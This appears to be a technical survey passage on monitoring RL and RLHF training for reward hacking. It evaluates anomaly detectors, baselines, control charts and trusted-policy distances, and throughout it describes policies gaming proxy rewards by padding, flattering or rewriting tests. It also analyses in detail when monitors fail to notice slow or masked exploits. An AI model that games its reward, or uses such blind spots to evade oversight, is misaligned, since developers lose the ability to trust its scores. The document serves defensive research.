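A weighted vote of all six had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, for an F1 of 0.80. At these rates, it would catch about 375 exploiting episodes in the whole labelled set, miss about 84 and raise about 103 false alarms. An isolation forest alone had an F1 of 0.67. An LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal episodes and flags those it reconstructs badly, had an F1 of 0.70.

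These figures are much less encouraging for language models than they look. The specification gaming and proxy optimization detectors compare the proxy reward with the true one, which is easy in a game where a program can read both. In RLHF, the true reward is the gold score, which developers can rarely measure during training. Only the last two detectors in the table work from the proxy scores alone, and they have the lowest F1 scores.

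Shihab and colleagues also removed the detectors one at a time. Removing either the specification gaming detector or the proxy optimization detector lowered the F1 of the vote from 0.80 to 0.76. Removing either of the score-only detectors lowered it by about 0.01. They never removed both of the detectors that need the true reward, so the study does not show how well the other four would do together. That four-detector version is the one a language model developer could most easily build.

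Even the two score-only detectors would need changes to work with a reward model. An episode in a game can contain a long series of rewards, and the isolation forest uses features such as their trend and the number of sudden jumps. A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, so there is no series. A developer would have to calculate the features across a batch or a stretch of training, which the study did not test.

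Some details weaken the comparison with other methods. The paper describes the LSTM autoencoder's training data as 2,156 "non-hacking" episodes, but that is the size of the full labelled set, a fifth of which contained exploitation. If the description is accurate, the autoencoder learned some exploitation as normal behaviour. A random forest trained on the experts' labels reached only 0.60, below the isolation forest, which used no labels. This is odd, since the random forest had more information, and it suggests that the baselines may have been weaker than they could have been.

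The paper also reports two values for the vote's AUROC, which is the probability that the vote ranks a random exploiting episode above a random normal one. The value is 0.808 for the labelled episodes and 0.863 in a chart covering "all experimental conditions". The paper does not discuss the gap, but the different data may explain it.

In January 2026, Shihab, Akter and Sharma replaced this version with a revision called *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Its abstract gives the same precision and recall for the same number of labelled episodes, but for a new method that changes the scorer's inputs in controlled ways. The new method may include some of the old detectors, but two different methods would be unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point on both measures, so it's hard to know which method the figures describe. They are best treated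 as provisional until someone else repeats the experiment.

### Gradual, sudden and intermittent onset

The best tool depends partly on how exploitation begins. Shihab and colleagues classified 67% of cases as gradual, developing over 200 or more episodes, 24% as sudden, developing within 10 to 20 episodes, and 9% as intermittent. These shares varied by algorithm. With A3C, which explores aggressively, 34% of cases were sudden, while with SAC, which updates the policy more cautiously, 78% were gradual. PPO had the highest share of intermittent cases, at 14%. Shihab and colleagues do not say whether they based these shares on the experts' labels or the detectors' votes. If they used the votes, the shares partly reflect what the detectors are good at finding.

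CUSUM suits gradual onset, and a z-score can catch a sudden jump, but both can miss intermittent exploitation. Suppose exploitation produces a z-score of 2.8 in every tenth batch and zero in the others. No batch exceeds a z-score threshold of 3, and the CUSUM rises to 2.3, then falls by 0.5 per batch, reaching zero before the next burst. The top-percentile gap may still catch these batches if a few very high scores cause the increase.

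Language models can also switch quickly to an exploit that was rare at first. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode programming tasks with two known loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They define onset as the first step at which at least half the sampled answers exploit a loophole. Policies that exploited the loopholes more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Changing the order of the tasks, the learning rate or the number of answers per task changed when onset occurred, even with the same starting policy.

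The timing also varied between runs with identical settings. Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of five more runs of the same kind, with an average error of 24%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11%, probably because it could average over 100 simulated runs. Even several earlier runs therefore give a monitor only a rough idea of when to expect the onset.

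### The default settings of one monitor

Some developers already use simple checks of this kind. rlwatch, a small open-source Python library, includes one called *Reward hacking proxy*. The library can send alerts by Slack, Discord or email, and it also monitors for other training failures, such as a policy that has stopped exploring and repeats itself.

The detector ignores the first 50 training steps, then uses the next 20 to calculate a baseline variance, which stays fixed for the rest of the run. It issues a warning when the variance of the scores exceeds 3 times the baseline and a critical alert at 6 times. If the developer supplies individual scores, the detector also collects up to 200 of them, runs the dip test, and warns at p < 0.05. According to the documentation, the variance check is the main signal in practice.

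With these defaults, an exploit must raise an answer's score by at least 2.8 standard deviations to trigger even a warning, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. The 4-point bonus from the earlier table raises the variance to 3 times its baseline, the warning level, when about 15% of answers use the exploit. The variance peaks at 5 times its baseline, which is too low to trigger the critical alert. The padded answers in the first worked example gained only 1 point. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, padding can raise the variance to at most 1.25, however many answers use it.

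With pass/fail rewards, the variance is q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers that pass. If a policy starts at 5% and learns to solve half the problems without cheating, the variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, or 5.3 times the baseline, and sets off a warning. If it starts at 10%, the variance can never reach the 3 times baseline needed for a warning, whether the policy learns to solve the problems or to cheat on them. rlwatch recommends a higher multiplier for pass/fail rewards, which prevents some false warnings but makes the check even less sensitive.

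The fixed baseline is also completed late in a short run. The runs that Deng and colleagues recorded averaged about 230 steps, so the first 70 steps would be nearly a third of an average run. An exploit that spreads during those steps becomes part of the baseline. After an alert, the documentation sensibly advises reading the answers to find the exploit, then repairing the reward function or adding a check that rejects the exploit.

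### Exploits that leave no mark

The scores change in exactly the same way whether every answer improves by 1 point or every answer gains a feature that the reward model overrates by 1 point. No formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases unless the overrated feature produces a pattern in the scores that real improvement does not.

Habits such as padding, formatting and agreeing with the user can spread evenly through the answers, and then they produce no such pattern. In practice, a habit will raise some scores more than others and so change the shape of the distribution a little, but real improvements are also uneven and can have the same effect.

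An exploit can also replace real progress as the source of rising scores. If quality stops improving just as padding begins to add the same amount to the score per step, the average keeps rising at the same rate. CUSUM then has no deviation to accumulate, even if the expected curve was exactly right.

Scores with a fixed maximum hide some exploits that would otherwise be extreme outliers. On a scale from 1 to 10, an answer that exploits the reward model can score no higher than an excellent answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that exploits are often subtle in real training where a language model marks answers against a set of criteria.

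With pass/fail rewards, the pass rate determines the variance, the skewness and every other statistic of a batch's score distribution, so the shape of the distribution adds no information. A program that solves the problem and one that fools the tests both score 1. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 70%, no one can tell from the scores alone how many of the new passes came from programs that solve the problem.

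## What should scores be compared with while the policy keeps changing?

Every statistic on the proxy score needs a record of normal scores for comparison, and this record goes out of date because healthy training raises the average. Scores from step 50, for example, come from a worse policy than the one at step 500. If a monitor keeps the old record, ordinary progress sets off alarms, but if it keeps updating the record, it will treat an exploit that spreads slowly enough as normal.

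In a hypothetical run, the average score of a batch varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, and genuine improvement adds 0.02 points per step. Later, the policy finds an exploit that adds another 0.002 points per step, while genuine improvement continues at the same rate. The exploit's effect grows slowly, but after 500 more steps it has inflated the average by 1.0 point, ten times the standard deviation.

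### Fixed and moving baselines

The simplest baseline is a fixed one, the average score at the start of training. If the alarm level is three standard deviations (0.3 points) above it, genuine improvement raises scores to that level in 15 steps. Soon afterwards, almost every batch sets off the alarm, whether or not the policy ever finds an exploit.

A moving baseline avoids this by comparing each batch with the average of the previous 50. Those batches are 25.5 steps old on average, so a healthy batch scores 25.5 × 0.02 = 0.51 points above their average, and the developer must treat 0.51 as the normal gap. Once the exploit has been running for 50 steps, the gap is 25.5 × 0.022 = 0.56. The increase of 0.05 is half a standard deviation, too little to notice in any one batch. The increase also stays at 0.05, because the exploit now raises the baseline as fast as it raises the newest batch's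 score.

A CUSUM could still detect a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, in about 40 steps on average. But the developer would have to know that the healthy gap is exactly 0.51, and genuine learning that sped up from 0.020 to 0.022 would trigger the same alarm.

Taking the standard deviation from the same 50 batches makes the monitor even less sensitive. The trend spreads out their scores, so the standard deviation is about 0.31 instead of 0.1. The typical z-score is then 1.65 before the exploit and 1.67 once the exploit has filled the window. A steady rise that fills the window can't push the typical z-score above 1.75, no matter how steep the rise is.

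Epidemiologists partly address this problem by leaving a gap between the new case count and the baseline, so that the first cases of an outbreak don't raise the baseline. The Early Aberration Reporting System, a set of rules for spotting outbreaks, includes one called C1 that compares a new count with the previous seven. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes a second rule, C2, which skips the two counts just before the new one and uses the seven before those. In the invented run, comparing each batch with those from 51 to 100 steps earlier would triple the exploit's effect, from 0.05 to 0.15 points, but it would also triple the effect of any change in the speed of honest learning. *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* points out that such short baselines assume a fairly stationary background, which a training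 run doesn't have.

### Removing the trend

A developer can instead subtract the expected rise and monitor what is left. For example, the developer can fit a straight line to the scores of the last 50 batches, extend it by one step and subtract the predicted score from the new batch's score. In a healthy run the difference averages zero. When the exploit begins, the scores rise above the line, but the line soon steepens as it is fitted to the new scores. The difference peaks at 0.016 points after 17 steps, about a sixth of the chance variation, and then shrinks back to zero. This method is worse than the moving average at detecting a slow exploit.

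A line fitted once, early in the run, keeps the same slope even if an exploit later raises scores. If that slope is right, scores will be 0.3 points above the line 150 steps after the exploit begins, and a CUSUM would raise the alarm after roughly 50 steps.

| Baseline | Gap before the exploit | Gap after 500 steps of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Average at the start of training | Grows by 0.02 per step | 1.00 more than without the exploit |
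| Average of the last 50 batches | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Average of the batches 51 to 100 steps back | 1.51 | 1.66 |
| Line through the last 50 batches | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Line with the true slope of honest learning | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The method in the last row of the table is less ideal than it looks because the developer has to estimate the slope. With 50 clean batches, the standard error is about 0.001 per step, half the size of the exploit. If the estimate is too low by that much, a healthy run reaches the alarm level after 300 steps. With 100 clean batches, the standard error falls to 0.00035, which would be small enough to detect this exploit if honest learning raised scores in a straight line.

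Honest learning rarely continues at a constant rate for a whole run, since the easy improvements tend to come first. Suppose it slows from 0.020 to 0.018 points per step just as an exploit begins adding 0.002. The total is still 0.020, so every baseline in the table gives the same gap as in a healthy run. A 10% slowdown is not unusual, so this doesn't require much of a coincidence. A slowdown close to that size would also hide most of the exploit.

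Shihab and colleagues tested detectors on games and simulated robots. The detectors take some of their settings from early training, using a regression that gives outliers little weight. Exploitation in these experiments mostly emerged between episodes 200 and 800, so the start of training was fairly clean. Language model training may not have such a clean period. In experiments on rubric-based training, Wang and colleagues gave a judge model a hidden preference for a feature such as self-praise and recorded when the policy began to exploit it. The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478 across six runs. In the run with the earliest onset, calibrating on the first 100 batches would have included more than 30 from after exploitation began.

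A late onset causes a different problem, because the policy at step 50 may be a poor guide to healthy behaviour at step 400. Shihab and colleagues expect detectors in production to need continuous retraining because of concept drift, a change in the pattern that a model has learned. They leave detectors that adapt with the policy to future work.

### Charts that update themselves

Quality engineers have worked on adaptive baselines for decades. A classical control chart has two phases. The engineer first estimates the normal average and spread from clean data, then monitors new data against these estimates. Bourazas (2024), in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, notes that a shift during the first phase can spoil the estimates and therefore the monitoring. Self-starting charts skip the first phase. They compare each new value with the average and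 standard deviation of all earlier values, add the result to a cumulative sum (CUSUM), and then add the value to the record.

This kind of chart can be slow to detect a shift that follows only a few normal values, which limits its use in a training run that has no clean history. Bourazas simulated two such charts with normally distributed data, both set to give a false alarm every 370 steps on average. When the mean shifted by half a standard deviation after only 10 normal values, the charts took 266 to 332 steps to report it, depending on the settings, which is hardly sooner than a false alarm would have come. When the shift came after 100 normal values, the charts took 43 to 46 steps with the best settings.

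The difference depends on how many normal values the record holds before the shift. If the shift comes after 10 values, then 10 steps later half of the record is shifted values and the baseline has moved halfway towards them. After 100 normal values, the same 10 steps move the baseline at most a tenth of the way. Bourazas also found that settings chosen to detect large changes quickly increased the risk of absorbing small ones into the baseline.

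If a continually updated chart misses a shift at first, or nobody acts on the alarm, the evidence of the shift gradually disappears from the chart. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017), which deals with measurements of direction, shows that such a chart eventually returns to what looks like its normal state after a change. The same happens with ordinary data, and the paper warns users to take corrective action as soon as they diagnose a change. According to *Distribution-Free Control Charts Based on Runs and Patterns* (2018), a long period without alarms can mean that the process is fine, or that it went wrong earlier and the chart adapted. A developer who first looks at the chart at step 800 can't tell which. Saving every alarm and freezing the baseline after each one would help, but only with changes that triggered an alarm.

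Self-starting charts also assume a constant average in normal operation, so a developer would have to remove the trend from the scores first. Some charts allow the average to change. Abbas, in a dissertation on control charts, compares tests that check for a sudden jump between the two halves of a moving window while the underlying signal varies slowly. These tests are designed to treat slow change as normal. They might catch a policy that switches to an exploit within a few steps, but they aren't meant to find the exploit in the invented run.

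No published experiment seems to have measured how quickly an adaptive baseline for reward model scores absorbs an exploit during training. The nearest evidence is in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026), a preprint about simulated robots whose sensors slowly go wrong. Hong trained the robots' policies with PPO, then trained a second network to predict each sensor reading from the one before. Detectors monitored the prediction errors. Each test had 300 clean steps, followed by up to 700 in which an error in the velocity readings grew at a constant rate.

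In all four environments, the share of tests in which a detector raised an alarm jumped from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range of drift rates. Hong interprets this as slower drift passing for normal variation. The length of the tests may explain part of the effect, because the detectors compared the errors with those from the clean steps, and a drift that kept growing would probably have stood out eventually. The policies also stayed fixed, so the detectors had no genuine learning to confuse with the fault.

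Hong's results on transfer may be more useful to someone setting an alarm, because settings that work in one environment may be nearly useless in another. Within three environments, a simple formula relating the threshold to the detector's settings explained 89% to 97% of the variance, but one formula for all four explained only 45%. For one of the robots, Walker2d, detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of tests even when there was almost no drift.

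### An expected curve based on KL

A monitor could compare each batch's score with the scores from earlier runs at the same KL. A change in the learning rate affects a curve of score against KL less than it affects a curve of score against training steps.

Comparing a new run with a score curve from earlier runs assumes that the earlier runs were healthy. If they continued past the peak of the gold score, the curve includes the usual amount of exploitation, and a new run can follow it while the answers get worse. Cutting the curve off at the peak would solve this, but the developer would need gold scores to find the peak. The curve may also not transfer to a new reward model or a different type of policy.

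A monitor based on KL is fairly good at detecting exploits that raise the score a lot for little KL, such as the flattering tone in an example from the survey by Wang and colleagues, because they lift the score above the curve. It is worse at detecting exploits that need more KL for the same gain. Suppose real improvement raises the score by 1.2 points for every unit of d, the square root of the KL divergence. If padding also raises the score by 1.2 points per unit, a policy that stops improving and starts padding stays exactly on the curve.

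### Changes in the prompts, the reward model and the settings

The average score can also change for reasons unrelated to what the policy has learned. The limericks in the earlier example scored 2 points more on average than the bug fixes. If the share of limericks in a batch rises from 10% to 25% at the expense of bug fixes, the average goes up by 0.3 points, as much as genuine learning adds in 15 steps.

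Some developers deliberately change the mix of prompts during training, for example by moving from easy prompts to hard ones. The average score may then fall even as the policy improves. In the programming tasks that Deng and colleagues studied, the easy-to-hard order also made exploitation worse, so changing the mix may make the exploit appear sooner as well as disturb the baseline.

A good way to correct for changes in the mix of prompts is to compare the policy's scores with the starting model's scores on the same prompts. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024), the starting model writes several answers to each prompt before reinforcement learning begins, and the reward model scores them. Training then uses these scores as a reference for the policy's scores on that prompt. A monitor can subtract them in the same way, which cancels the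 free constant c(x). This takes little compute because the starting model writes the answers only once.

Subtracting the starting model's score does not remove gains from genuine learning. In the invented run, the difference between the policy's score and the starting model's still grows by 0.02 points per step, as fast as the gap to a fixed baseline. The subtraction also fully corrects for changes in the prompt mix only if the policy has improved equally on all prompts. Suppose it has gained 2 points on hard prompts and 0.5 on easy ones. With equal numbers of both, the average gain is 1.25 points, but with 80% hard prompts it is 1.7. That 0.45-point difference would set off a three-sigma alarm even though the policy is the same.

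Running every checkpoint on one fixed set of prompts avoids that problem too, but it takes extra computation and misses exploits that work only on prompts outside the set. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also uses the starting model's answers as a fixed reference, but it looks for outliers inside the reward model instead of comparing scores.

Changes to the reward model are harder to correct for. If a developer adds 0.5 points to every score to centre them, the chart jumps by five standard deviations while the policy's incentives stay the same. Doubling every score does change the incentives. With β unchanged, it has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, because

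2r − β · KL = 2( r − (β/2) · KL )

A developer who retrains the reward model can score some old answers with both versions and use them to convert one scale to the other. The choice of answers affects whether an exploit stays visible. Suppose the old reward model overrated half of the policy's recent answers by 1 point because they contain padding, and the new one scores them correctly. Switching to the new model lowers the average by 0.5 points. If the developer matches the scales on these recent answers, the conversion adds the 0.5 points back and removes the best available evidence of the exploit. Matching them on the starting model's answers, few of which contain the padding, leaves the drop visible. The drop wouldn't prove exploitation, because the new reward model has its own errors, but it would be a good reason to read the answers.

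The KL coefficient β changes the expected score as well. If the starting model's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the policy that maximises the training objective has

gain in score = σ²/β

KL = σ²/(2β²)

With σ = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the eventual gain from 2.0 to 2.5 points and the KL from 2.0 to 3.1 nats. This looks like a second burst of learning when the score is plotted against training steps, but both points lie on the same curve when it is plotted against KL. In theory, then, a baseline based on KL needs no adjustment. Real runs may not follow the theory exactly, since the penalty shifted the proxy score at a given KL in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

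A developer can record each of these changes and start a new baseline afterwards. Restarting often is risky, though, because each restart discards clean history, and if an exploit is already spreading, the new baseline includes it from the first batch.

### Control runs

A second run with the same prompts and settings would show much of the same drift, so the difference between the two could reveal an exploit. Researchers often use such a control. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without a known loophole, using ten random seeds for each condition. The experiments on rubric-based training have a similar control, in which the judge has no hidden preference.

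These researchers knew which flaw to remove because they had chosen or built it. A developer looking for an unknown flaw cannot make the same control. Repeating the run doesn't help much, because both policies may find the same exploit at about the same time. Using a different reward model for the control is better, but two models trained on similar preferences may well overrate the same things.

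Even a clean control has limits, because healthy runs learn at different speeds. If those speeds have a standard deviation of 0.001 points per step, a typical run will be about 0.5 points from the average after 500 steps. Ten controls would give a good estimate of that average, but more controls would not reduce the monitored run's own variation. The exploit adds 0.002 points per step, which is only two standard deviations, so about one healthy run in 44 would gain points as fast as an average run with the exploit.

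Controls also take a lot of compute. The runs by Deng and colleagues averaged about 28 processor-hours on A100 chips, for models with at most 4 billion parameters. A single control for a large commercial run could double the compute needed for training.

### Ratings at intervals

A safer way to update a baseline is to have people rate a sample of the policy's latest answers and add new scores to the record only if the ratings have improved too. This keeps an exploit out of the baseline as long as the raters notice it. But if the ratings come every 100 steps, genuine improvement adds 2 points between rounds, so the monitor still needs an expected rate of progress for the steps in between.

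A developer can also use the ratings to measure the exploit directly, as a change in the average difference between proxy scores and ratings on the same scale. If the difference for individual answers has a standard deviation of 1, and people rate n answers in each of two rounds, the standard error of the change is √(2/n). In the invented run, the exploit inflates the score by 0.2 points in 100 steps. For this to be three standard errors, each round needs 450 ratings. After 500 steps the inflation is 1.0 point, and 18 ratings per round are enough. A developer with a small budget can therefore detect the exploit only after it has done much of its damage.

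In practice, 18 would be optimistic. Noise in the reward model makes the difference grow even in healthy runs, so the developer also has to check whether the ratings are still rising. Raters can become stricter or more lenient over a long run. Including the same old answers in every round would reveal this, but would require more ratings. Shihab and colleagues had experts label only about a seventh of their episodes because labelling them all would have cost too much, and people can usually judge a game faster than a long answer to a difficult question.

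If the raters share the reward model's bias toward long answers, padding raises their ratings along with the proxy score, and that gain becomes part of the baseline.

### One curve with two possible causes

No baseline can help distinguish a real gain from an overrated one if both produce identical scores. If the policy in the invented run had learned a new skill instead of an exploit, and the skill raised scores on the same answers by the same 0.002 points per step, any detector that uses only proxy scores would be just as likely to raise an alarm.

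At every threshold, the detector will falsely flag the same share of such skills as it catches of such exploits, so its AUROC is 0.5. This applies both to a z-score with a fixed baseline and to a large neural network trained on thousands of earlier runs.

In their work on rubric-based training, Wang and colleagues could separate quality from bias only because they had added the bias themselves, as a 0.5-point bonus for any answer with a chosen feature. Training a model on health questions without the bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the training score kept climbing while the benchmark score fell to 36.1. With a bonus for certain words, the policy exploited the judge but still improved on its starting benchmark score, reaching 44.4.

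Exploits and real skills sometimes produce different score curves, and a detector can use the difference if someone has measured how often each pattern occurs. Suppose the policy exploits the reward model in 20% of runs, and the score bends suddenly upward in 60% of those runs but in only 30% of healthy ones. Out of 100 runs, 12 with exploitation and 24 healthy ones would show the bend. A bend therefore raises the probability of exploitation from 20% to 33%, which is useful, but two out of three alarms would still be false. The percentages would have to come from runs with known gold scores, and they would apply to a new run only if its exploits and skills resembled those in the earlier runs.

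## Does distance from a trusted policy reveal exploitation?

A developer can also compare the behaviour of the policy in training with that of a trusted policy, one that people have examined and found acceptable. If the policy in training starts to act very differently, something may have gone wrong, whatever the scores look like. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) turned this idea into Polynomaly, a benchmark for anomaly detectors.

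The policies are small neural networks that steer cars, set pandemic restrictions, dose insulin or play a video game. Each simulation has a formula for the designer's true objective, so the gold score is known exactly.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards that differ from the true objective. Some give the right goals the wrong weights, some replace a goal with a similar quantity, and one measures traffic in only part of the road network. For each proxy, they trained networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

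| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Does the gold score fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards speed in place of short commutes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalises health costs too little | No |
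| Pandemic | Ignores political costs | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalises shooting | No |
| Blood glucose | Rewards low health risk in place of low cost | Yes, gradually |

The third row is the clearest case. Cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, and the policy controls some of the cars. Smaller networks merge their cars, which slows the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. This raises the average speed because cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, but the average commute gets much longer because some people never leave the ramp.

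Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change a phase transition. At some critical network size, the policy switches to a different behaviour and the gold score drops sharply. A developer who had seen only the smaller networks would have had little warning, so the researchers conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch every case.

There is some evidence of similar jumps in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in model size for exploitation in a coding environment. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a rapid switch within single training runs on LeetCode problems. For about ten steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then went back to solving the problems until about step 25, when successful exploits began to take over. Two models showed this pattern, with five random seeds each.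 A checkpoint from step 20 would have looked like a good trusted policy, only a few steps before the exploits returned.

### How the Polynomaly detectors work

The trusted policy in Polynomaly is a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable gold score, though not the highest possible one. In one task it has a single hidden layer of four units. The detector compares an unknown policy with it as follows:

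1. The unknown policy acts in the simulator for several complete episodes, or rollouts.
2. At regular intervals, the detector takes the situation that the unknown policy has reached and computes how likely each policy is to choose each action there.
3. It calculates the distance between these two action distributions.
4. It combines all the distances into one anomaly score, using either their mean or their range.

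In the traffic simulation, the detector compares the policies every 10 steps in 5 rollouts of 270 steps, which gives 135 distances. In the pandemic simulation, it compares them at all 200 steps of 32 rollouts, which gives 6,400.

Pan and colleagues used two distances. If P and Q are the action distributions and M is their average, ½(P + Q), then:

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

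Hellinger distance = ½ · sum of (√P − √Q)² over all actions

Many textbooks also take the square root of the second expression. In the pandemic simulation, the policy can tighten, loosen or maintain the restrictions. Suppose the trusted policy would choose these with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the unknown policy with 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then 0.22 nats and the Hellinger distance is 0.24. Their maximum values are 0.69 nats and 1, whereas KL divergence becomes infinite if the unknown policy takes an action that the trusted one never would.

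The choice between mean and range determines what kind of difference stands out. A policy that differs from the trusted one by 0.1 on every comparison has a mean difference of 0.1 and a range of zero. A policy that differs by 0.02 on 26 comparisons and by 0.5 on one has a mean difference of 0.04 and a range of 0.48.

### Results on 74 policies

The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on the five tasks.

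| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed near merge only | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed for commute | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
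| Pandemic, political costs ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. The two detectors that use the mean do little better than chance at detecting the stopped cars, the benchmark's best-known exploit. Using the range works much better in the pandemic task, possibly because the larger policy differs mainly in when it tightens restrictions.

Most of these figures are very uncertain because there are so few policies. The first task has 7 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, or 21 pairs. An AUROC of 81% means that the detector ranked 17 of these pairs correctly, and one more mistake would have lowered it to 76%. Random rankings of these ten policies would have an average AUROC of 50% with a standard deviation of 21 points. Of the 15 results in the table, only the 88.1% is more than two standard deviations above chance. Still, both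 Hellinger detectors score above 50% on all five tasks, so the distances probably carry some information.

Pan and colleagues also give the best F1 score that each detector can reach at any threshold. All three reach 0.82 on the first task, which is no better than flagging all ten policies. Flagging them all gives a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%, for the same F1 score.

The labels are another weak point. One of the three researchers labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its gold score with those of the other policies. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous policies, which real monitors would also have to handle.

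The main limitation for monitoring a training run is that the policies differ in network size. A detector might succeed partly because large networks behave differently from a small trusted one, whether or not they exploit anything. Polynomaly doesn't test whether a detector can tell when a single policy goes wrong during training. Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid policy for different numbers of steps, and its gold score rose and then fell, but they did not run the detectors on it.

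### Exploitation relative to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces this case-by-case judgement with a definition based on a reference policy, which for a chatbot would be the starting model. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the gold score over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Exploitation occurs if a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower average gold score than the reference policy.

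The correlation requirement rules out rewards that nobody would call a proxy. For example, training on the gold score with its sign reversed would lower the gold score, but not by exploiting a proxy. The definition does not limit how wrong the proxy can be in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

This definition is lenient as an alarm threshold. On the earlier worked curve of gold score against KL, it places the start of exploitation at about 55 nats, where the policy is no better than the starting model. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) instead defines exploitation for a change from one policy to the next. An update induces exploitation if it raises the proxy score and lowers the gold score, so on the same curve exploitation begins at the gold score's peak, about 7.4 nats.

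Both definitions depend on what the designer wants. In Pan and colleagues' glucose task, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the gold score is the cost of treatment, so a policy that gives more insulin to keep the patient safer counts as misaligned. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same kind of simulation, but with cost as the proxy and health as the gold score. Measuring the distance between policies cannot show which choice of gold score is right.

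### Visited states and chosen actions

The Polynomaly detectors compare the actions two policies would choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing the situations the policies get into, using the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair.

Small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy at every decision, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

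Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in the gold score. Their counterexample includes a good state and a bad one, and the proxy reward is higher in the bad one. Suppose the reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1% per step, the new policy leaves it with a probability of 2%, and the task lasts roughly 100 steps. The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to two thirds. With probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% and a task ten times as long, the divergence falls to 0.0004 nats and the shift is the same.

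For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of distance are the same, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL divergences are also equal if each word is treated as a separate action. They expect the two distances to differ when models hold longer conversations or use tools, where the policy's earlier choices affect its later inputs.

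Their experiments use distance as a penalty during training, so the evidence for detection is indirect. If the penalty prevents exploitation but still allows improvement, exploitation must require more distance than real improvement does for the same gain in proxy score. The table shows median gold scores over five seeds. The last column uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, a distance that is highly sensitive to rare behaviour.

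| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The glucose result supports the argument best. A penalty on actions prevented the disaster but left the policy no better than the reference, while a penalty on visited states allowed a large improvement. In the chatbot row, the last two columns differ only in the distance formula, and the gap between them is small compared with the variation between seeds. The table shows each method at the penalty weight with the best gold score, which a developer without gold scores could not have picked.

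### When distance can clear a policy

Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a lower bound on real improvement. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold scores under the reference policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that score under the reference policy. Then:

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) )

χ² is the ratio of the new policy's probability of each behaviour to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The bound requires that the reference policy could have produced everything the new policy does.

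To prove the bound, we standardise both scores under the reference policy. The difference between the proxy score and ρ times the gold score then has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ² under that policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy at distance χ² can shift a quantity's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference policy. The average difference can therefore grow to at most √(1 − ρ²) · √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

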